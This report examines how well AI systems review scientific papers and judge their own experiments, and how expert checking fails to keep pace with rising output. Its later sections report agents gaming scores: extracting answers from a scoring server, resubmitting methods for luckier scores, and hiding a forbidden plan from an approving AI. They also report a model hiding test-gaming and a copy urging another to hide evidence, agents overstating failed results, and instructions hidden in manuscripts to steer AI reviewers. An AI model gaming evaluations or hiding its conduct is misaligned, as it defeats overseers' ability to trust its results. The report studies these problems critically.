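The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low. They leave out alarms that the judges found ambiguous, and the judges were mostly AI models. A person checked the scoring of found errors for only one paper, and no person checked the false alarms. The rates also differ by type of criticism. Across the leading systems, 67% of alarms about mathematics in the machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of alarms about general problems.

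The choice of model and instructions made a bigger difference than anything else. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine-learning papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%. Anthropic's agent Claude Code could run programs and download cited papers, but with a short instruction it only read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions it wrote 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers, and the share of errors it found rose by 32 percentage points, though it still never opened a cited paper. So a laboratory could have a capable checker and get poor checks because nobody got it to use its tools.

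Human reviewers found 29% of the errors in the trial of 522. The best AI systems found more than twice that share, but Gemini with the one-sentence instruction and the two small models found far less. The comparison is rough because the AI systems and human reviewers were tested on different papers with different errors.

### Missing text, shared blind spots and wasted attention

The errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statements that they had registered their plan in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and published the best one, but no AI reviewer flagged the omission. The same weakness would matter in a laboratory. If an agent tunes the new training recipe but leaves the old one on its default settings, every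 sentence in the write-up may be true even though it leaves out this difference.

AI reviewers also tended to miss the same errors in Litvak's data. Together, the eleven systems on his leaderboard caught 93 of 100 errors, so all of them missed seven. If they had missed errors independently, at their individual rates, all eleven would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500. Some errors are harder for every reviewer to catch, which is one reason checkers' mistakes are correlated. Combining models from different companies still helped a great deal, but running the same model three times found no new errors.

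Each extra reviewer also adds comments that someone has to read. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven per error caught. Together, the eleven systems made 3,641 comments, presumably with many duplicates. Some comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right, because the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not measure false alarms.

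The Carnegie Mellon team's figures show the trade-off. The team measured precision, the share of comments that were valid.

| Tool | Comments per paper | Precision | Valid comments per paper | Other comments per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

CMU Paper Reviewer wastes the least of a reader's time but also makes the fewest valid comments. An author with a week to revise might prefer OpenAIReview, but a laboratory screening hundreds of results a day would probably want fewer false alarms.

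Tests that use planted errors may make AI reviewers look better than they are, because AI models usually plant the errors and may choose ones that other models notice easily. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) raises this concern about its own test, and a manual audit found that only 82.5% of its planted errors were real errors. No one knows how often each kind of error occurs in ordinary papers, either. If omissions are common, a score of 71 out of 100 could be far too optimistic.

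### What a manuscript can hide

An experimental paper may report numbers that its own data do not support, and a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot tell. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* In a setup called ResearchArena, three coding agents produced 117 computer-science papers, carrying out each project from the idea to the finished paper.

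The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave 5.59 to a sample of human papers that ICLR 2025 accepted and 5.34 to a sample that ICLR rejected. On this evidence, the agent's papers were about as good as an average submission.

But the AI reviewer could barely tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 for the AI reviewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human scores had helped decide which papers got in. Zhang and colleagues also read the AI reviews and judged that they favored 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a paper that the AI reviewer favored would have only a slightly higher chance of acceptance, about 41%.

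Zhang and colleagues then had AI agents review the papers again with access to the code, logs and output files. Average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The researchers also inspected all 117 papers by hand and found three main kinds of failure: fabricated results or references, too few experiments, and experiments that did not match the plan.

| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
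|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code the highest average score, although nearly a third of Claude Code's papers reported results or settings that did not match its files. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference. They used models from early 2026, so newer agents may fabricate less.

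Fabricated results are the clearest reason to give reviewers more than the manuscript. A careful reader can notice that an agent used only one small dataset, but no reviewer, human or AI, can tell from the manuscript alone that its numbers differ from the log file. An AI laboratory can easily give reviewers the code and logs from its own experiments, since it already has them.

Authors can also mislead an AI reviewer on purpose. Ananya covered this problem in Science News in July 2026, in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Guo notes that earlier studies steered AI reviews with instructions hidden in a manuscript, and that confident wording raised the scores. But in Guo's own test, deleting authors' statements about the limits of their work changed the models' rankings by only about one percentile point, so admitting those limits made little difference. These tests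 involve papers by human authors, but an agent that learns from an AI reviewer's scores could discover similar tricks without anyone intending it.

A model's memory of published papers can distort tests that use them. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct first author of 27 papers from ICLR 2026 when it saw only their titles. Of the papers with decisions, the older Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 it claimed to recognize, compared with about five expected from its usual acceptance rates. The papers in King and Worthington's test go back to 2019, so Claude may have seen published versions of some drafts, an advantage the human reviewers did not have.

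### What the tests measure at each level

Editors' preference for an AI review probably reflects how clear, thorough and useful it looks. An error-detection score measures whether a reviewer finds known faults that a reader could find in the text. Neither measures whether a paper's findings would hold up if someone repeated the experiment.

Tests of AI reviewers therefore offer little evidence about whether AI can reproduce results. Even the agents in ResearchArena with access to the files were asked to compare reported numbers with saved outputs. This is faster than a rerun but would not expose a faulty script that always gives the same wrong answer. Human reviewers have roughly three hours per paper, so they don't have time for reruns either.

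The best AI reviewers are probably already better than a typical human reviewer at finding mistakes that appear in a paper's text, provided they have good instructions and the right tools. They are weaker at noticing what the paper leaves out.

There is less evidence that AI reviewers can judge whether a result supports its claim. In a test described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught problems with code, data and technique but missed problems of interpretation and context, so they were useful alongside the human reviewers but could not replace them. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns against using checks such as whether numbers reproduce and citations are real to separate good science from bad. A paper can pass all of these checks and still draw the wrong conclusion.

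Nobody has a reliable measure of what a paper is worth. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who has tested AI assistance for reviewers, finds that AI is good at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026). Guo has committed in advance to checking whether the models' rankings predict ICLR's decisions, due on December 16, 2026, as well as one human reviewer's score does. This is a partial test because even a model that predicted every decision would only be predicting committees' choices, which depend partly on which reviewers each paper happened to get.

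## Can AI agents judge their own experiments?

Researchers make most of their judgments about experiments during the research, before reviewers read a paper. When an agent reports that a new training recipe gained 1.2 points, someone has to decide whether to train more copies, try a second test or drop the idea, and that decision determines the agent's next day of work. If agents could make these decisions well, people would have far less checking to do.

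In 2026 several teams reported on agents that ran research projects from idea to final result. Agents beat human researchers in two of these studies and mostly failed in two others. The studies used different models and tasks, but much of the difference in results depended on whether people had given the agents a score to improve.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's next-step test, run on its own researchers' work, comes closest to testing everyday research judgment. When a researcher had taken a detour, a Claude judge given the session's outcome preferred Claude Opus 4.5's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. When the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

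If the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview and a quarter of the moments in a typical session are detours, the judge would prefer the model's step 31% of the time overall. It would prefer the model's step half the time only if more than two-thirds of all moments were detours. The test therefore suggests that Claude often has a better idea when a researcher is about to go wrong, but it does not show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Claude's better ideas at those moments help only if someone can tell when they occur.

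Hindsight also affects the result, because the judge knew how each of the researcher's steps had turned out. Almost any sensible alternative would look better than a detour that had wasted time, and an untested alternative would look worse than a strong step that had worked. The strong moments therefore rule out a judge that always prefers AI suggestions, but not one that mostly goes by outcomes. Hindsight doesn't easily explain the rise from 51% to 64%, however, because the models faced the same moments. With only 129 detours, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

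This test measured success by how the session ended, which the models could not know because they saw only the beginning. A researcher halfway through a session cannot know the ending either. To judge its own work, an agent would have to notice a detour while taking it, and Anthropic did not test that.

Anthropic's success rates for whole sessions also depend on how carefully users check Claude's work. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session counts as a failure if the user corrects a mistake, and may still count as a success if the user misses it. The rate can therefore rise because Claude works better or because users check less carefully.

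### A research problem with a score

Agents do much better when they can see a score after every attempt. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the strong model learned from the weak one's predictions, some of which were wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

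*gap recovered = (method's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)*

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 worth of computing and model use. In the example, the researchers' best method would reach 64.6% accuracy and the agents' best method would reach 79.4%.

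The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers were adjusting existing methods to set a baseline, and at eight hours a day they had about 112 working hours between them. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test questions. Even so, these advantages probably don't fully explain a fourfold difference.

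People made the problem scorable by choosing the question, the data, the two models and the formula, and by keeping the correct answers on a server that the agents could only query. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team picked this problem because it had a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. People also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did, instead of four times.

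One of the agents' methods shows how far they could go toward supplying a measure themselves. It rewarded the strong model for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two replies swapped places, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer. The method recovered 93% of the gap. But a model that confidently prefers the worse reply in both orders would earn the same reward, and the researchers had to compare the result with the real answers to know that the measure had worked.

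The agents also tried to cheat. On a set of math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, the agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting their predictions, flipping one, and submitting again to see which version scored higher. They did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

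Taking five answers this way would gain little. If the test had 1,000 questions and the gap covered 100 of them, an agent that had been guessing on those five would get about 2.5 more right, adding 0.025 to its score. But it could repeat the trick many times. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. The team found and disqualified these entries, so people supplied both the scores and the judgment about which ones counted.

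The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other problems. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, while the second best recovered 75% on math and made coding results worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows it had recovered 78% of the gap. Nobody seems to have tried the method that recovered 97% at that scale, so the failure is weaker evidence against the agents than the summary implies.

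Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. They report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions takes them far less time than coming up with the solutions would, as Leike predicted in 2022. They expect understanding and verifying to get harder if developers train agents only on outcomes, because the agents may find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

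### Ten safety problems with ready-made tests

A larger study in August 2026 used the same approach on problems closer to those AI companies have to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program.

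The researchers designed the score to discourage narrow tricks. It combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and then takes a root. A method that closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on each of three benchmarks scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero, even though both have an ordinary average of 60%. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's math, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

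The agents' best methods worked on all ten problems. They also did better than the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%.

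Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human researchers and the agents had very different chances. The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't improve their ideas, while the agents picked the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would still look about 8 points better than it was. Only four of the seven problems had a human idea that scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. On those four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to pull ahead.

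A further experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative about judgment. They started 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, whereas directions from people had helped a lot in the April study. The agents in this August experiment used a newer model and began with a shared survey of earlier research, and either change could explain why they no longer needed the guidance.

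The agents depended much more on people's choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let them optimize against a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other tests. The agents chose what to try, but they found methods that really worked only because people had chosen several different tests and checked each one beforehand.

The version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog states that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. That overstates the case, because fallible people picked the benchmarks, and a language model grades the answers on some of them. The other version refers more cautiously to benchmarks specified in advance.

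The agents cheated in at least 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI system that approved methods before they ran. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, confirmed the cases. If its copies share blind spots, the true rate is higher.

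Chen and colleagues also tried agents on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent raised the early version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. The result is more promising at production scale than the one in April, but the agent had been optimizing for that same audit, which covered only the ten problems.

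Chen and colleagues leave to future work whether their agents could have written the tests themselves. They suggest a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation, and note that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research also lacks such benchmarks. They worry most about errors that both agents and people miss, because a laboratory would then trust a safety method that does not work, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

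### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score. They gave an agent the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so it could not look up the answers. Each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

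Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except with a fault in the software that connected the model to its tools. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

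The agents had good reason to know that their papers were weak. Each could call on an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. For example, it described the traits that one agent studied as hand-picked, and David Africa, an author of the persona paper, later objected that the agent seemed to have picked them by hand. But the reviewer mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the one outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

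This is some evidence that AI systems judge research better than they produce it, which would help developers who want to train agents on an AI reviewer's verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the main weakness of this evidence is that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak rejection where the authors thought a clear one was warranted.

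The agents checked details much better than they judged the direction of the work. In five cases, a secondary agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. One agent also found a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the agents hid or distorted results to make a paper look better.

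The agents misjudged how much a failed test should count. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tried them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when they found no effect. The agent working on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. If a small test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three good ideas once each will drop all three about 34% of the time. With tests that detect 80% of real effects, it would drop all three less than 1% of the time.

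After a few signals inside the model failed, the other agent decided that no such signal could work and wrote a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

In these two runs, the researchers supplied the measure of success, and the AI reviewer gave the agents a rough version of it. But the agents did not readily start over when the verdict was bad. People at Anthropic have listed recognizing a dead end among humans' advantages, and these runs support that view.

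The study covered only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI system had written the work. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, as they disclose. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. However, Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent an extra day and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found a real-world dataset, whereas the Claude agent had mostly relied on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to properly test the one it chose.

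### Calling a failure a success

Earlier agents made the opposite mistake, declaring success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra (2026) call this "overexcitement" and list it among six recurring problems in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper with models from 2025. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

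Another of these problems makes overexcitement harder to detect. In one project, the plan was to combine two specific techniques for simulating an environment and planning within it. Training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, so the coding agent replaced the design with a simpler standard method and described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. If the replacement had trained well, its score would have been real but would have measured a different idea. A rerun would reproduce the score exactly, and only someone comparing the code with the plan would notice the substitution.

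Trehan and Chopra built an agent to check each result against its hypothesis and look at the statistics. A second agent was supposed to decide what to do after a failure, but it rarely ran because people stopped most of the failed experiments themselves. People also edited the successful paper to tone down its optimistic claims. When the conference asked how much of the work AI had done, the team put it at 95% or more for designing experiments, running them and writing the paper. That figure measures labor, and the small human share included deciding which experiments had failed.

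The agents in the 2026 study reported negative results honestly and gave up too easily, while these older agents claimed too much. Newer models may be more honest, but the studies also used different tasks and instructions. In both studies, the agents drew conclusions that went well beyond what their experiments could support.

### One model, three scores

Sometimes a result depends almost entirely on how people judge individual runs. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

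GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with such runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
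|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the runs with cheating are left out and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the same ten runs can put the model below, at or above that threshold, depending on how cheating is counted.

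The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Anthropic estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months, so the difference equals about a year and a half of progress. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of every model METR had measured.

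METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR supplied the tasks, the automatic grader and the rule against cheating, but still could not settle on one number.

GPT-5.6 Sol could not have supplied a better figure. An agent that counted every run that passed the tests as a success would have included the cheating runs and arrived at the highest figure. An honest agent could report its own shortcuts, but METR notes that this model tended to conceal misbehavior. In one incident that OpenAI described to METR, a copy of a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence.

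Even the lowest figure is too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more worried about a later model that showed far less misconduct, because that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

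## What happens when results outgrow the supply of expert checkers?

METR's evaluators could not settle on one number even though they had only one model to judge. A laboratory whose agents finish hundreds of experiments a week has much less expert time for each one.

Expert checkers are scarce when too few people can do the job, and outpaced when output grows faster than any number of them could keep up with. If a laboratory has five checkers who each spend 20 hours a week on checking, and each result takes two hours, they can check 50 results a week.

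| Results a week | Share that five checkers can check | Checkers needed to check everything |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 6 |
| 120 | 42% | 12 |
| 240 | 21% | 24 |
| 480 | 10% | 48 |

At 60 results a week, the laboratory is short of checkers, but hiring one more person solves the problem. If output doubles every four months, however, the laboratory needs 48 checkers after a year, 384 after two years and 3,072 after three. Cutting each check from two hours to one makes up for only one doubling, or four months of growth.

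### Papers, reviewers and untested ideas

Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose 68%, from 11,603 for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026, while its pool of reviewers grew 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674 (ICLR, 2026).

The figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 comes from a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), not from the conference. The post included a screenshot of another researcher's table, which lists 55,972 submissions for 2026. That is nearly three times ICLR's own count, so it is probably the total for all years up to 2026. Guo's study of reviewer disagreement covered 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, which is a firmer minimum and already 87% more than the year before. The 60,000 figure may include abstracts that were never followed by a full paper.

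ICLR reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about 4.2 each. At that rate, four reviews for each of 36,464 papers would take about 34,600 reviewers, and 60,000 papers would take about 57,000.

The organizers of ICLR 2027 say the shortage of expert checkers partly predates AI research tools. Machine learning has grown so fast that newcomers outnumber experts, and newcomers may not recognize common mistakes in experimental design. AI tools then made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper, including for people who can't verify its main claims.

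Submissions are also rising at arXiv, the website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore doubled over eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives 26,646 for September 2025, which means growth rose from 30% that year to 51% the next. Volunteer moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the site, not whether it is correct, yet the September 2026 submissions still led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

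According to The Insider, moderators increasingly see studies that authors have split into several papers. The number of findings has therefore probably grown less than the number of papers, but someone still has to read each paper.

Scientists outside computing report a related problem. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The team recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not measure whether the untested hypotheses were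 any good.

The backlog is only partly due to a shortage of experts, since many of these hypotheses are waiting for laboratory work. The time scientists spend checking AI output is more relevant here. They reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output, which is at least an hour and three quarters a week for a typical saving.

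### Code review at one company

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month, and they reached that target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

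The table applies the study's percentages to a company that starts with 100 proposed changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19 | 260 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Changes on which a person commented | 39 | 65 |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and still fell behind. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, but a reviewer with twice the load has less time to read each change.

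By April 2026, about 32% of proposed changes to the company's software got no human review, and the company merged about 85% of all proposed changes. Even if no person had reviewed any of the rejected changes, the company merged at least 17% of proposed changes without human review. By this report's definition, it had automated the checking of those changes.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may have caught little to begin with. Any damage may also take longer to appear, because these measures miss security holes, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers one company that was keen on AI and put no limit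 on its use, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. It is good evidence of how a firm copes when its reviewers fall behind, but much weaker evidence that this firm did so safely.

### How much checking do people really do?

Counting human reviews is a poor way to measure human checking if reviewers can pass the work to an AI system. A 2026 experiment at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, shows how hard this is to detect. The experiment, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), compared a rule that banned language models at every stage with one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper.

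For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to either rule, and the organizers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer.

Many reviewers broke the rules, and three ways of estimating how many under the ban used AI gave very different answers.

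| Method | Sign of AI use under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Text detector | 47.8% of reviews |

For the first method, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's file that told any AI system to include two particular phrases in its output. This almost never flags an innocent reviewer, but it misses anyone who rewrote the output or used AI without uploading the file. The survey depends on people admitting that they broke a rule. Only about 7% of the conference's reviewers answered it, and Kim and colleagues excluded those identified by the hidden phrases. The detector, Pangram, can mistake human writing for AI writing. It can also flag reviewers who checked the paper closely themselves and broke the ban only by having AI improve their English.

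The true rate of AI use affects what the near-identical scores mean. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to one rule or the other. According to the detector, the share of reviews with signs of AI was only 13 percentage points higher under the looser rule. If using AI raised a reviewer's score for a paper by half a point, the average score under that rule would be about 0.06 points higher, which is within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.07 points either way. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used AI under the looser rule and 22.5% did under the ban. If those rates held for the randomly assigned reviewers, the same half-point effect would produce a gap of about 0.35 points, which the experiment would easily have detected.

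In the experiment, changing the rule made almost no difference to scores and decisions. Both rules forbade AI from doing the judging, so the experiment did not test what would happen if it did. Even under the looser rule, 14.8% of the reviewers surveyed said they had used AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the rule prohibited. The rule did not mention checking technical correctness, and 40.7% said they had used AI for that. Some reviewers said they had relied on AI more than they intended because of their workload.

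A laboratory could have the same difficulty with its own records. If every result carries a person's approval, the log records who approved it but not whether that person read the code, skimmed a summary or pasted the result into a chatbot. The decisions might also be the same in each case until the AI system missed an error that a careful reader would have caught.

### Where new experts come from

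Catalini, Hui and Wu, whose model treats verification as the scarce resource, also worry that automation will shrink the supply of verifiers. They call one mechanism the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by doing it for years, starting with simple tasks. If agents take over those tasks, firms hire fewer beginners, and fewer people become experts.

The main evidence for this loop is research cited by Catalini and colleagues, and reported in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed occupations fell by around 16%. That is consistent with the first step, firms hiring fewer beginners, though employment can fall for other reasons. It isn't evidence about the later step, a shortage of experts, which would take years to appear.

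Suppose a profession has 100 experts, of whom 10 leave each year. Twenty beginners start each year, and half of them become experts five years later, so the number of experts stays at 100. If firms halve their hiring of beginners now, there will still be 100 experts in five years, so the problem will be easy to miss. The number will then fall by five a year, reaching 75 ten years from now. If firms double their hiring as soon as the decline begins, the first extra experts will arrive five years later.

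Machine-learning research does not yet fit this pattern, since ICLR complains of too many newcomers for the available experts. But many of those newcomers may not become experts if they delegate the work that would have taught them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, though it notes that this does not establish a lasting loss of skill. It suggests that doctoral students write their own summary of a question, compare it with an AI system's and defend their choices to a supervisor. Beginners might then learn by checking instead of by doing, but nobody has shown that this produces equally good experts.

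The second mechanism is the codifier's curse. Each time an expert records a verdict on an AI system's work, developers can use the record to train a machine to give such verdicts. The five checkers in the example produce 2,600 such records a year. Doing their job well may let their employer replace them sooner.

This mechanism is plausible because developers do train models on expert labels, but there is little evidence that it has replaced expert checkers. Murray reports Catalini's argument that senior employees are producing the data that trains their replacements, but gives no measured case. At the software company, AI review grew as human review shrank, but He and colleagues do not say that anyone trained the AI reviewers on the company's review records.

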